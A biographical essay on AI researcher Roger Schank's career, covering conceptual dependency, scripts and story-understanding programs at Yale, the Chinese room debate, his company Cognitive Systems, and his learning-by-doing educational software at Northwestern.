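# Roger Schank: his career in artificial intelligence and education

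## Education, Stanford and the argument that meaning comes before grammar (1946–1974)

Roger Schank (1946–2023) was an American artificial intelligence researcher. He spent the first half of his career trying to make computers understand ordinary language, and much of the second half building teaching software based on a theory of how people learn. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Professor Emeritus Roger Schank Passes Away* (2023), he was a professor at Stanford from 1968 to 1973 and worked at Yale from 1974 to 1989, then moved to Northwestern University. He later held posts at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere, and he founded companies from his Yale years onward.

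Schank was born in Manhattan, attended Stuyvesant, a selective public high school, and studied mathematics at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University), where by his own account he had a C average. In *Language and Memory* (1980), he recalled that as an undergraduate he was already interested in thinking, in simulating it on a computer, and in language, but that no department accommodated all three interests. Linguists took little interest in cognition, psychologists did not accept that a program could state a theory, and computer scientists distrusted anything as mushy as AI. He chose linguistics and took his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin under the linguist Jacob Mey. His thesis, *A Conceptual Dependency Representation for a Computer-Oriented Semantics*, is dated 1969, so he was already at Stanford when he received the degree.

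### What it meant for a computer to understand

Around 1970, researchers judged that a program understood a sentence if it could do something sensible with it, such as answer a question, obey a command, or translate or rephrase the sentence. Early translation programs had worked more or less word by word, and they had failed. The celebrated success was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd published in 1972. Its user typed requests in English to move simulated blocks and pyramids, and could ask where they were. Wasserman pointed out in *Physical Object Representation and Generalization*, a 1985 survey, that the tiny domain hid most of the method's limits. Winograd (1973) observed that most researchers worked on a single component of language, such as syntax or memory (he filed Schank under "semantic connections"). Question-answering systems, he noted, had to handle the whole process and could do so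 only over a narrow range.

Programmers supplied these programs' knowledge by writing it down in symbols. One symbol might stand for dogs and another for mammals, with a link labelled IS-A between them. If the programmer had also recorded that mammals breathe air, a general rule let the program conclude that dogs do too. The symbol for dogs has no meaning to the machine apart from such links and rules, so the choice of symbols matters a good deal: it determines which conclusions the program can reach easily. Schank wanted to know what symbols should stand for the meaning of a whole sentence.

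### Conceptual dependency

Schank started from translation. People who know two languages pass easily from one to the other and seem to think in neither, so he reasoned that the mind must hold meanings in a form that belongs to no language. He admitted that his only evidence for this guess was his intuitions, since he had no training in experiments and psychologists were then busy testing Noam Chomsky's theories of grammar.

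Conceptual dependency was his notation for that language-free form. It was meant to give sentences with the same meaning the same representation, whatever words they use. In the first version, of 1969, the representation was still mostly English words joined by arrows. The new feature was a fixed set of permitted relations among the concepts, which the parser (the part of the program that analyses a sentence) could use as expectations. An action needs an actor, for example, so a parser that has found an action but no actor can look for the actor next. Even this version required knowledge of the world. "I hit Fred on the nose" and "I hit Fred in the park" have the same grammatical shape, but the nose is part of Fred and the park is where the hitting took place. A parser without information about where a person can be located will get one of them wrong.

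Verbs were the harder problem. The group had been numbering the senses of words like "have" to distinguish "have a soda" from "have ten dollars" and "have cancer", and there was no obvious place to stop. The sentence "I want money" led them to a solution. Their old diagram showed the money going somewhere by itself, as if it were the actor. The corrected diagram showed an unknown person passing money to the speaker, with slots for the giver and receiver but no name for the giver's action. They called this action "trans". It also served for "give", "take", "buy" and "sell", and they began to look for others like it.

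These became the primitive acts, a small set of basic actions to which the notation reduces every verb of action. "Trans" became ATRANS, the transfer of an abstract relation such as possession. Here is how it handles some simple sentences:

| Sentence | Act | Actor | Object | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary a book | ATRANS | John | book | John | Mary |
| Mary was given a book by John | ATRANS | John | book | John | Mary |
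| Mary took a book from John | ATRANS | Mary | book | John | Mary |
| John sold Mary a book: first transfer | ATRANS | John | book | John | Mary |
| John sold Mary a book: second transfer | ATRANS | Mary | money | Mary | John |

The first two rows are identical because the notation is meant to remove the difference between active and passive. "Take" differs from "give" only in who acts. The notation represents a sale as two transfers, each of which is the reason for the other. "Mary bought a book from John" produces the same pair, so the program needs no special rule for turning buying into selling, of the kind the philosopher Jerrold Katz had proposed.

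By 1975 Schank's theory had eleven acts. PTRANS is a change of physical place ("go"), MTRANS is a transfer of information ("tell"), and MBUILD is the combining of thoughts into a new one ("conclude"). Seven others are bodily: PROPEL, MOVE, GRASP, INGEST, EXPEL, SPEAK and ATTEND (directing a sense organ at something). The theory treated conditions such as fear or illness as states that acts could cause.

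Reducing verbs to primitive acts mainly helped with inference. In Schank's account, a primitive act's only meaning in the system was the set of conclusions it triggered. From any ATRANS, the program could conclude that the receiver now had the object and the giver no longer did. If the object had a normal use, the program could also infer that the receiver might be about to use it. A programmer could write such rules once for each act instead of once for every English verb.

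One of his examples shows how far this goes beyond grammar. One person asks, "Do you want a piece of chocolate?" and another answers, "I just had an ice cream cone." Any listener understands this as a refusal, though neither sentence contains one. To find it, the program has to spell out the chain of events behind the question (wanting the chocolate, being handed it, eating it, feeling satisfied) and recognize from the answer that the second person is already satisfied.

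Schank wrote that the group cared less about whether this system of acts was ultimately correct than about whether it was usable. With one agreed form for most sentences, a large group of students could write programs that exchanged data with each other. That is a good engineering reason to use the system, but a much weaker reason to believe that people think in ATRANS and PTRANS, and his critics would criticize this weakness.

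### MARGIE

An early parser that Schank wrote at Stanford with Larry Tesler and Sylvia Weber relied too heavily on syntax. In 1972 he and three younger colleagues began designing a full system called MARGIE. Christopher Riesbeck wrote the part that turned English into conceptual dependency structures, Charles Rieger wrote the memory and inference parts, and Neil Goldman wrote the part that turned the structures back into English.

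In one of its two modes, MARGIE paraphrased sentences. In an example that Wasserman reprinted, it was given "John advised Mary to drink the wine" and produced a sentence to the effect that John told Mary that drinking the wine would benefit her. The generator worked from the structure, not the original wording, so the program must have represented "advise", at least roughly, as a transfer of the information that a certain act will leave the hearer better off.

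In the other mode, the program listed its inferences. From "John gave Mary an aspirin" it concluded, among other things, that John believes Mary wants an aspirin, that Mary is sick, that she wants to feel better and that she will swallow the tablet. None of this strictly follows, and Mary might be fetching the aspirin for her father. The designers wanted such guesses because listeners make them constantly. A few printed examples are not enough to establish how much English the program could handle.

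Schank's approach had two problems. The first was that Rieger's program drew inferences automatically from every new piece of information, without a particular question to answer. Each inference could trigger more, so a single sentence might produce a large number of them, with little to indicate which mattered. The second was connected text. Schank conceded that the group had stayed with single sentences because they did not know how to represent anything longer. They then tried linking sentences by cause, under the rule that acts result in states and states make further acts possible. The resulting chains were, in his words, "both very precise and very cumbersome", and they did not help with some ordinary stories. For example, no sequence of small causal steps leads from the bare fact that a man has walked into a restaurant to his paying the bill. Schank's remedy was the script, a stored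 sequence of expected events, which he worked out at Yale.

Wasserman also objected to the notation itself, because reducing verbs to a few acts loses some of their meaning in certain contexts, and because most programs built on it recorded almost nothing about static facts, such as what an object looks like.

*Conceptual Information Processing*, published in 1975, describes this work and includes long chapters by Riesbeck, Rieger and Goldman. In the preface, Schank wrote that he had begun the work as a graduate student at Tracor, a company in Austin. He said that people at first considered it well outside the mainstream of linguistics, so he had to find support "in odd ways". He and some of the others wrote the book during a year at the Institute for Semantics and Cognition in Castagnola, Switzerland, paid for by the Dalle Molle foundation. That year fits the gap between his leaving Stanford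 in 1973 and his arrival at Yale in 1974.

### The quarrel with the linguists

The mainstream view was that of Chomsky, a linguist at MIT. His *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the speaker's actual use of it, which is affected by limited memory and distraction. He made competence the subject of linguistics, and there is a good case for doing so. English speakers can tell that his most famous example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", is a well-formed sentence although it is nonsense, and that the same words in reverse order are not. So they know something about form that does not depend on meaning. Children acquire this knowledge early and from incomplete evidence, and a theory of grammar might explain how. If linguists also had to explain everything people conclude from what they hear, they would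 have to account for all of human knowledge and would lose sight of the question about grammar.

Schank thought this was backwards. In *Information is Surprises*, Schank (1996) gave an example of the arguments he might have had in the late 1960s. He would say that "John likes books" means that John likes to read. Conceptual dependency reached that meaning by listing books in its dictionary as things one reads and filling the empty action slot with reading. Schank imagined Chomsky answering that John stands in a relation of liking to books and might not care for reading. Chomsky's side is right that the sentence does not entail reading, since "John likes books but never reads them" is odd but not contradictory, and might be true of a collector. Still, nearly everyone who hears "John likes books" assumes that John reads, and a theory of understanding has to explain why. Schank's deeper objection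 was that psychologists were running experiments based on Chomsky's work while Chomsky kept memory out of the theory. He thought Chomsky was trying "to have it both ways". He also called Chomsky his serious enemy and said he was not sure he was over the anger.

*The Goals of Linguistic Theory Revisited*, a Stanford memo by Schank and Wilks (1973), is the fullest early statement of his side. Yorick Wilks was another researcher on language and computers, with a rival system. They first argued that no observation could count against the grammar, because Chomsky left sentences with grammatical mistakes out of the data and the grammar being tested defined what a mistake was. This seems overstated, since it would surely count against a grammar if it rejected sentences that every speaker accepts. Their case was stronger when they cited the psychologists Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett, who were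 sympathetic to Chomsky but had warned against claiming that the operations by which a grammar builds its descriptions of sentences are psychologically real.

Their best argument was that linguists' rules ran only one way, from an underlying structure to the finished sentence, although linguists described them as relating meaning to sound without favouring either direction. A hearer has to go the other way. Schank and Wilks noted that the linguist does too, since he looks at a sentence, decides privately what it means and only then draws the diagram. Nobody wrote down how he worked out the meaning, which was the step that most needed explaining. Schank and Wilks took up a sentence that the linguist James McCawley had discussed, "My buxom neighbor is the father of two." Linguists asked how a grammar could avoid producing it or could mark it as odd. For Schank and Wilks, a speaker starts from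 something he wants to say, so there is nothing to block, and a hearer who notices the oddity still has to work out what the speaker meant.

This kind of inference involves guesses, which can be wrong. Schank and Wilks saw no reason to exclude them from linguistics for that reason, since people make wrong inferences all the time and then correct themselves. Like Chomsky, they were happy to ignore distraction and slips of the tongue. But they held that even an ideal speaker has a limited memory and knows things about the world, and that a theory of language should include both.

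The linguists Dresher and Hornstein (1976) replied in kind with *On some supposed contributions of artificial intelligence to the scientific study of language*, a critique of nearly eighty pages in the journal *Cognition*. They criticised Winograd, Schank and Marvin Minsky of MIT, among others. They held that a scientific theory of language must identify the principles by which human language is organised and explain how children acquire it. Someone who wants a working program, they argued, need do neither. He can settle any awkward question arbitrarily as long as the program runs, and the result understands language only in some very limited setting. They also argued that Schank's diagrams explained nothing, because each was one of an infinite number he might have drawn.

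Much of this criticism is fair. In his remark about usability, Schank came close to conceding that he could have chosen other primitives, and he had no experiments that favoured his set. But the charge that the diagrams explain nothing goes too far. The inferences depend on the choice of acts, so a bad choice would make a program draw silly conclusions or miss obvious ones. That is a real but loose constraint on an account of how sentences are understood. It doesn't help explain how a child learns grammar, which was what Dresher and Hornstein wanted to know.

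Schank and his student Robert Wilensky published a response in the same journal in 1977. By 1980, Schank partly accepted Dresher and Hornstein's refusal to count his work as linguistic theory. He wrote that "in one sense they are right", because he had become interested over the years in how people process language and represent what they know, and he no longer regarded these as questions specifically about language.

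## Yale: scripts, memory and the AI boom (1974–1989)

Schank came to Yale in 1974 as an associate professor and became professor of computer science and psychology in 1976. He directed his laboratory, the Yale Artificial Intelligence Project, until he left in 1989. He also chaired the computer science department. The reference entry *Schank, Roger C(arl)* dates his term from 1980 to 1985, but *Artificial Intelligence Just Lost a Leader*, by his former colleague Richard Lipton (2023), gives 1981 as the start.

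As an undergraduate, Schank could not find a department that would let him study thinking, language and computing together. By the late 1970s enough researchers shared those interests to form a discipline, cognitive science, which he helped to organise. Northwestern Engineering credits him with co-founding the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and founding the Cognitive Science Society in 1979.

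Much of the laboratory's work consisted of doctoral theses, each built around a program. Richard Cullingford wrote SAM, which used scripts to read stories, and Robert Wilensky wrote PAM, which used the characters' plans. Wendy Lehnert studied how a program should answer questions, Gerald DeJong and Michael Lebowitz wrote programs that read news reports, and Janet Kolodner wrote CYRUS, a model of one man's memory. Jaime Carbonell, Ashwin Ram and Lawrence Hunter were also Schank's students.

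### Scripts

At Stanford, Schank's group had tried to connect the sentences of a story by cause and effect, but the chains became too cumbersome to use. He found a shortcut with Robert Abelson, a Yale social psychologist who had been simulating political beliefs on a computer. People know from past visits what happens in a restaurant and don't have to work it out each time. A program could likewise store the whole sequence once and look it up.

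Schank and Abelson called such a stored sequence a script. The restaurant script in their *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding* (1977) lists roles (customer, waiter, cook, cashier), props (tables, menu, food, check, money), conditions for starting (the customer is hungry and has money) and results (the customer is no longer hungry and has less money). It has four scenes between the start and the finish, written in the primitive acts of conceptual dependency. Paying, for example, is an ATRANS of money.

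SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism, used scripts in three steps. A parser first turned each sentence into a conceptual dependency structure. SAM then looked for a script that fit the opening sentence and matched each later sentence to an event in it. Finally, it added the events between the matched ones to form one connected chain. Another program could search the chain to answer questions, or turn it back into English as a longer version of the story.

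One of Schank's examples is a story of three sentences. John goes to a restaurant, asks the waitress for coq au vin, then pays the check and leaves. A program such as SAM would complete it roughly like this:

| Scene | In the story | Added from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Entering | John goes to a restaurant | He finds a table and sits down |
| Ordering | He asks the waitress for coq au vin | He reads a menu and chooses; the waitress tells the cook; the cook prepares the dish |
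| Eating | Nothing | The waitress brings the food; John eats it |
| Leaving | He pays the check and leaves | The waitress brings the check |

The program can therefore answer that John ate coq au vin, although no sentence mentions eating. This is a guess, since John might have lost his appetite, but any reader would make the same one.

Schank compared the restaurant story with another that had the same grammatical structure. In the second story, John goes to a park, asks someone there for a mouse, picks up the box and leaves. Each sentence is clear, but a reader can't tell why John wanted a mouse, whether he got one or what the box has to do with it. The first story could mention "the check" without introducing it because checks are part of the restaurant script, but readers have no script that would explain "the box" in the second.

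Scripts also had some experimental support, which conceptual dependency had lacked. In 1979 the psychologists Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner had people read short stories about routine activities. The readers later "remembered" actions that belonged to the routine but weren't in the stories. This is good evidence that people fill in missing events from general knowledge, but not that they store that knowledge as a fixed list of acts for each kind of occasion. Another result from the same experiments made the fixed list doubtful.

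### Expectation failure and reminding

Scripts covered little beyond the ordinary visit. For less routine stories, a program had to reason about the characters' goals and plans, which are the subject of much of the 1977 book. In one story given to PAM, a man who needs money takes a gun into a liquor store. The program needs no robbery script if it can treat the gun as a way to threaten the owner, and the threat as a way to get money.

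The idea that each script is a self-contained block in memory also could not explain Bower, Black and Turner's finding that readers mixed up similar routines. Someone who had read about visits to a doctor and a dentist might recall an action from one as part of the other. In his 1980 paper, Schank broke scripts into smaller pieces that many situations could share, under structures he called MOPs (memory organization packets). For example, the waiting-room scene is stored once and used for visits to both doctors and dentists, so whatever a person learns about waiting rooms in one place is available in the other.

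The programs also never learned anything. In his 1983 article *The Current State Of AI*, Schank admitted this about almost everything his laboratory had written. However clever such a program looked, he wrote, nobody could believe it was intelligent after it had read the same story three times and failed "to get mad, bored, or even to notice." He proposed defining AI as the science of programs that improve themselves through experience, and acknowledged that this would disqualify most people in the field.

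In *Dynamic Memory* (1982), Schank tried to explain how such change happens. The book's central idea is expectation failure, an event that departs from what a script predicts. A restaurant customer has nothing to learn when the waiter brings the food as usual, but if the food never comes, the customer wants to know why and looks for an earlier experience that might explain it. Schank thought that we experience this search as being reminded of something.

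In his standard example, Schank complained to a friend that his wife always overcooked his steak. This reminded the friend of a time in England, thirty years before, when he couldn't get his hair cut as short as he wanted. Steaks and haircuts have little in common, so the friend can't have found the memory by looking under "food" or "England". Schank argued that the two experiences carried the same abstract label: someone agreed to perform a service but did not do it to the degree requested. The match is useful because one case can suggest an explanation for the other. The barber may have thought the request too extreme, and when Schank asked his wife, she gave the same reason.

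This is the root of case-based reasoning, solving a new problem by finding a similar past case and adapting it. In the 1983 article, Schank recommended this method for programs meant to act as experts. He thought experts handle hard problems by recalling unusual cases rather than applying rules, and he suggested an automated judge as a first project because law already works from precedents.

The steak story illustrates the idea persuasively, but Schank chose the label after he knew which two memories it had to connect. The friend could have labelled the haircut in dozens of other ways (a disappointment, a vanity, a misunderstanding abroad), and most of them would never have brought it to mind. Schank said that the "how" of such remindings was obvious, but it seems to me that the hard part is labelling an experience so that it turns up when needed, years later and in another setting. This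 is the indexing problem, and much of his later work depended on it.

Kolodner's CYRUS, the subject of her 1980 thesis, was a serious attempt at it. The program stored events from the diplomatic life of Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state. It grouped similar events, such as diplomatic meetings, and recorded what was typical of each group. It then filed each meeting under the features that set it apart, such as the topic or the person Vance met. When it had filed several meetings under the same feature, it created a subgroup and worked out what they had in common. CYRUS could therefore reorganize its memory as it took in more events, which SAM could not do.

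CYRUS could not search through every event in its memory, so a question had to supply enough detail to lead to the right one, and often it didn't. When asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, the program had no record of such a meeting. It inferred that they might have met at a state dinner, since wives attend these with their husbands. It then searched for a state dinner involving Vance and Begin, found one, and answered that the two women had probably met there. People often answer questions about their own past this way, by working out what must have happened. But Kolodner had chosen the features under which CYRUS filed diplomatic events, which are unusually orderly, and the program gave no method for finding the label that connects events as different as being served a steak and getting a haircut.

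### The Chinese room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that no improvement of this kind would ever amount to understanding. His 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs" used the Yale story programs as its example. Searle described a man who orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, and a program with a restaurant script could give the same answer. Searle disputed the further claims that such a program literally understands the story and that its workings explain how people understand it. He called this position "strong AI" and added that Schank was not necessarily committed to it.

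Searle then imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are a script, a story and some questions about it. He follows the rules and passes back symbols that answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. He is doing everything the computer does, but he does not understand a word of the story. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

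The usual answer is that Searle is only part of the system, and the whole system (man, rules and paper) understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Another answer, which Searle associated with Yale, was to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, to connect its symbols to things. He replied that the camera would only send him more symbols.

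Schank's reply, "Understanding Searle", appeared with Searle's article. He agreed that no program his group had written truly understood, and that none of them therefore explained human understanding, but he did not accept that this would be true of every future program.

Schank and Searle set different tests for understanding. Schank wanted a program to draw the right conclusions, notice when it was wrong and change as a result. SAM failed that test because it was a poor program, but even a perfect SAM would fail Searle's. Searle's argument shows that good answers alone don't settle whether anyone in the room grasps what the symbols mean. It is less convincing as a proof that no program could understand, because it relies on the intuition that if the man doesn't understand, nothing does, and defenders of the systems reply don't share that intuition.

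Schank later treated understanding as a matter of degree. *The Cognitive Computer* (1984), a popular book he wrote with Peter Childers, put most existing programs at the level of "making sense" of their input. According to Kirkus Reviews (1984), his group was working towards "cognitive understanding", but no machine would ever reach a truly human level of "empathy". The book also attacked the fashion for computer literacy, arguing that machines should learn to understand people, not the reverse.

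In his thought experiment, Searle assumed answers as good as a native speaker's, but the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that the Yale programs fell far short of this. A program with a restaurant script could not answer whether the waitress was wearing clothes, or whether she walked to the table forwards or backwards, though anyone who had understood the story could answer at once.

A related and largely correct objection was that each program worked only on a handful of texts for which its author had prepared the vocabulary and scripts. DeJong's FRUMP was a partial exception. It could read stories from a live news wire because it skimmed them for a few expected facts about each familiar kind of event. It is best remembered for reporting an earthquake after reading that the death of a pope had shaken the world. Lebowitz's IPP, which Wasserman surveyed in 1985, used MOPs to generalise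 from many reports of terrorism, but it handled only that subject. Readers can't tell from published successes how often a program failed on texts that nobody had prepared it for. Schank partly conceded the objection in 1983, when he wrote that each thesis had been a prototype of what the field could build "if only we would."

### Cognitive Systems

Schank founded Cognitive Systems in New Haven to sell programs that understood English. INPUT (1985), a market research firm's report, gives the founding date as 1979. Schank himself gave 1981, according to a reader who quoted him in a comment on *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (2016), a post on Schank's blog, Education Outrage. He also became the company's president in 1981, and its first employee, Steven Shwartz, joined that year, according to Wikipedia's *Draft:Steven Shwartz*. The company may have existed on paper earlier,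 but 1981 is the better date for the start of business.

Most of its products were "front ends", which let people question a database in English instead of a query language. EXPLORER did this for maps and records of oil wells. Le Courtier advised customers of a large Belgian bank on buying shares. A system for the US Coast Guard, nearly complete in 1985, read telexes from ships reporting their positions and routes, and used them to update a database. It was probably the closest of these systems to the laboratory's work on stories.

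Cognitive Systems had 23 employees, and INPUT estimated its revenue for fiscal 1984 at about $1 million. Building custom systems brought in 90 per cent of the revenue, and the rest came from licences for T, a programming language developed at Yale. Investors put $2.8 million into the company in March 1984. Its main competitor, Artificial Intelligence Corporation, had by then installed its own English front end at more than 250 sites. In 1983 Schank founded a sister company, Intelligent Business Systems, with Shwartz and William Bird. It sold accounting computers with a Cognitive Systems front end called EASYTALK, and had installed six by the end of 1984.

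People disagreed about how well the programs worked. In *Cognitive Systems* (1982), a message to an electronic bulletin board, Jonathan Slocum of the University of Texas described a demonstration in Houston. He reported that the company promised understanding comparable to a human's within the subject of the database, and that a slide read "DISADVANTAGES: None". The presenters praised the program's spelling correction, so a man in the audience asked them to misspell "scale" as "scle" in a command about the scale of a map. The program responded that there was a Bibb County in both Alabama and Georgia, and prompted the user to choose one. The next query in the prepared sequence did mention Bibb County, and the program gave the same response, this time correctly.

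Slocum left readers to suspect that the replies were canned. An ordinary bug might have produced the same result, and his tone was hostile. Still, the unplanned one-letter change was a fair test of a feature the presenters had just boasted about, and the program failed.

The following summer, a letter in *Psychology Today* complained that the company's program for an oil company was friendly only if the user gave it the input it expected. Shwartz (1983), in *Reply from Cognitive Systems*, answered that nobody had designed or advertised it as a general language system. He said that it performed extremely well within its subject and had impressed academics who tried it at a conference that February. He added that the letter's author was a programmer of the query language that the product was meant to replace. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, wrote that the front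 ends worked as long as the user kept to a restricted vocabulary and certain forms of question. They were useful commercial products, but fell some way short of the understanding that Schank's books were about.

Cognitive Systems sold shares to the public in 1986. Schank was its president until 1983 and then its chairman, and he resigned in 1988. Some accounts say he resigned as chief executive, although David Fox was president by 1985.

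He also started CompuTeach, an educational software company, in 1982, and left it in 1988. He said its programs contained no AI, only ideas about teaching reading and reasoning that had come out of AI research. In his later career, too, he would mostly apply ideas from AI research to education.

### The "dark ages" panel

In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its conference in Austin, Texas. Johnson put the attendance at more than three thousand, two thirds of them from outside universities. Many had come for expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The closing panel discussed whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript. Schank's Yale colleague Drew McDermott opened the panel by describing an "AI Winter", in which projects fail, companies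 lose interest and research money disappears. McDermott credited the phrase to unnamed others, and Schank did not use it.

He did predict something close to it. He said that large companies were setting up AI groups, and that many of the people in them had done little more than read a book. When those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior officials at the Pentagon, which paid for much of the research. He had made a similar argument in 1983, when he wrote that the entire future of the field depended on the success of the AI companies, one of which he owned.

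His main concern in Austin, however, was "not that expectations are too high, but that expectations are too low", by which he meant researchers' expectations of themselves. He said they had stopped arguing about unsolved problems and started giving slick talks as if everything were solved. Joining a company was easier than building a university laboratory, he said, and if nobody did the science, the field would end up in the "dark ages".

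Schank included himself among those who had promised too much. Ten years earlier Eugene Charniak, another language researcher, had warned him that he couldn't do everything he planned, and Schank had answered that he thought he could in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience. He now thought that fifty years might not be enough.

Other speakers were less worried. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointed customers would turn against research and thought they would just become better informed. Ron Ohlander, who managed funding at the Pentagon's research agency, expected some failures but thought that government money would continue and probably grow. Schank's forecast proved more accurate. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and business and government funding for AI shrank over the next few years.

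The warning is harder to reconcile with what he was selling. He told the panel that he didn't much believe in expert systems, while INPUT listed his company as a builder of them. He defended such products as "derivatives" of AI, respectable as long as nobody confused them with AI itself. But if Slocum's report is accurate, slides from Schank's own company had encouraged that confusion less than two years before. Schank told the audience that part of him was committed to producing working systems, which was the side the company's customers mostly heard from, and part to doing science.

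### Leaving Yale

Money caused friction at Yale too. In his 1983 article Schank complained that university administrations wanted scientific superstars but didn't want to pay for them, so a professor had to raise his own funds like an entrepreneur. He also competed hard for funds within the department. Lipton, who worked on the theory of computation, recalled him as "a scary guy", especially to junior colleagues in theory, because he had little regard for research outside AI. Schank once told Alan Perlis, a senior member of the department, whom he planned to hire for a postdoctoral post, and Perlis answered that Lipton had already filled it. Lipton heard this story from Perlis, and thought that Schank respected him more afterwards. Schank also supported Lipton for tenure and later tried to hire him at Northwestern.

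A former student, commenting under Lipton's article, called Schank's scariness an act. He said Schank did everything he could for his students and, when he left Yale, worked hard to make sure as many as possible finished their degrees.

Lipton had moved to Berkeley before Schank became chairman, so his memories show what Schank was like to work with but can't explain why Schank left in 1989. Disputes over money and colleagues may have made Schank more willing to leave. The more immediate reason was an offer of his own institute at Northwestern, with Andersen Consulting as its main backer, which Yale had not matched.

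## Northwestern: the Institute for the Learning Sciences and learning by doing (from 1989)

Schank arrived at Northwestern in 1989 as professor of computer science, education and psychology, with the money to found the Institute for the Learning Sciences (ILS). Most of it came from Andersen Consulting, part of the same organisation as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Garfinkel (1995), in *AI as Training Tool*, traced the deal to a chance meeting between Schank and some of the organisation's executives, who were spending about $200 million a year on training employees and wanted better results. They also wanted to improve Northwestern's weak reputation in computer science. Schank proposed that Andersen pay for long-term research on computerised training at Northwestern, then recover the money by using the results to train its own staff.

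Northwestern Engineering puts the grant at $30 million over ten years. Garfinkel reported $20 million, but the university received the money, so its figure is probably right. Other sponsors included IBM, the telephone company Ameritech and the US Army. About 25 colleagues came with Schank from Yale, and several of his former students, among them Christopher Riesbeck, Lawrence Birnbaum and Kristian Hammond, became Northwestern professors. ILS had more than 150 researchers by 1995 and 200 staff at its height, including programmers, graphic artists and specialists in the subjects it taught. Harvey Newquist, who published an AI industry newsletter, was unimpressed by Schank's three professorships. He said in the 1989 profile *Northwestern's New A.I. Hotshot* that either Andersen or Northwestern had got "a guy who's spread way too thin."

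The institute helped establish the learning sciences, a research field that combines education, cognitive science and computer science to study and design learning. Janet Kolodner, who had written CYRUS at Yale, became the first editor of the *Journal of the Learning Sciences* in 1991, and Schank published in its first volume. Northwestern later began awarding doctorates in the subject.

### Learning by doing

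At Yale, Schank had argued that people learn when something violates their expectations. At ILS he concluded from this that a teacher should give students something to try, let them get it wrong, and help them when they want to know why.

He set out the argument in *What We Learn When We Learn by Doing* (1995). Outside school, he argued, people are motivated to learn things because they have come to need them. Students, however, attend school because they have no choice, and companies train employees for problems they haven't met yet. Schank thought the best way to learn a job was to do it, without any particular preparation, while an expert stood by to help. He thought this seldom happened because beginners make expensive mistakes and nobody likes to fail in public. He proposed using simulations modeled on the flight simulator, in which a pilot can crash, work out what went wrong and try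 again.

Learning by doing was an old idea, and Schank quoted the philosopher John Dewey on it from 1916. His own contribution was an account in which learners acquire scripts through repetition, along with a stock of labelled cases. He imagined a school of fine dining where teachers could lecture on sushi, but a student who wanted to know whether a piece was typical, or how much freshness matters, would have to eat a good deal of it and compare. A lecturer's summary leaves out the details students need to make their own comparisons.

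Schank also described asking a class of students what they had learned recently. The graduate students said that a wok rusts if left dirty overnight, or that cheap paint doesn't work well. The undergraduates listed facts from history and methods from mathematics. He concluded that the undergraduates were copying what they were told while the graduate students were finding things out. But the graduate students were older and had just set up house in a new place, as he acknowledged, so they had more household discoveries to report.

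Schank thought universities were arranged for the benefit of professors. In an interview with Edge, he said that committees set degree requirements as political compromises, because professors of unpopular subjects can keep teaching them only if students have to take them. At Yale, he had found that doctoral students in AI had to study numerical analysis, the mathematics of computer calculation. He got rid of the rule by agreeing with the head of the numerical analysis group that neither group's students would have to take the other's courses. He said it would take a revolution to remove the linguistics requirement at Northwestern.

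*Engines for Education* (1995), by Schank and Chip Cleary, applied the argument to schools as a whole. *From Cases to Courses* (Macpherson, 2006), a Northwestern thesis, cited it for the claim that the most effective way to teach a skill is to put learners in situations that call for it and provide experts to advise them. ILS tried this with live role-play as well as software.

### The Sickle Cell Counselor

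The institute called its simulated tasks goal-based scenarios. The learner pursues a goal and gets advice as soon as they make a mistake. For example, a program for the British utility North West Water put trainees on the telephone with a customer who had found "bits in the water". A trainee might ask whether the bits were swimming, hear that they were, and tell her the water was contaminated. She would then call the health department. In fact, a crew had flushed a nearby pipe and stirred up rust, and the trainee could have learned this by asking a few more people.

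The best-documented example is the Sickle Cell Counselor, an exhibit at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry. *Interactive Model-Driven Case Adaptation for Instructional Software Design* (Bell, Kedar and Bareiss, 1994) describes its stages, and Garfinkel describes what a visitor saw.

The computer might call out to passers-by, "Help me out here, will you?" Visitors who sat down acted as genetic counsellors to a couple on video. The husband, LeRon, played by an actor, had sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, and the couple wanted to know whether their children would have it.

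The visitor first drew blood from each of them with a simulated syringe and put it in test tubes. A laboratory test called electrophoresis, which separates types of haemoglobin with an electric current, then showed which versions of the gene each person carried. Everyone has two copies, and a child gets one from each parent. Sickle cell anaemia results from inheriting the sickle version twice, so LeRon had two sickle copies and would pass one to every child. The risk therefore depended on his wife:

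| Wife's two copies | What a child inherits | Chance that a child has the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | A sickle copy from LeRon, an ordinary one from her | None |
| One ordinary, one sickle | A sickle copy from LeRon, either one from her | 1 in 2 |
| Both sickle | A sickle copy from each | Certain |

The program let the visitor work this out on an animated Punnett square, a grid that pairs each of one parent's gene copies with each of the other's. At any point the visitor could ask questions, which experts answered in recorded clips.

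Then the visitor had to tell the couple what to expect. If the advice made no sense, LeRon got upset and argued, and the visitor had to get the facts from the experts and come back. At the end, the couple returned "a year later" to say what they had decided and how it had turned out. Two other couples with different family histories gave visitors a reason to repeat the exercise.

### Finding the right story

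Most of the teaching in these programs came from videos of experienced people telling stories about their work. Schank had explained his reasons in *Tell Me a Story* (1990), arguing that people hardly ever say anything new. Instead they draw on a stock of stories, and conversation depends on finding the right one at the right time. He wrote in *Where's the AI?* (1991) that this is easy for a grandfather with three stories but hard for anyone with thousands.

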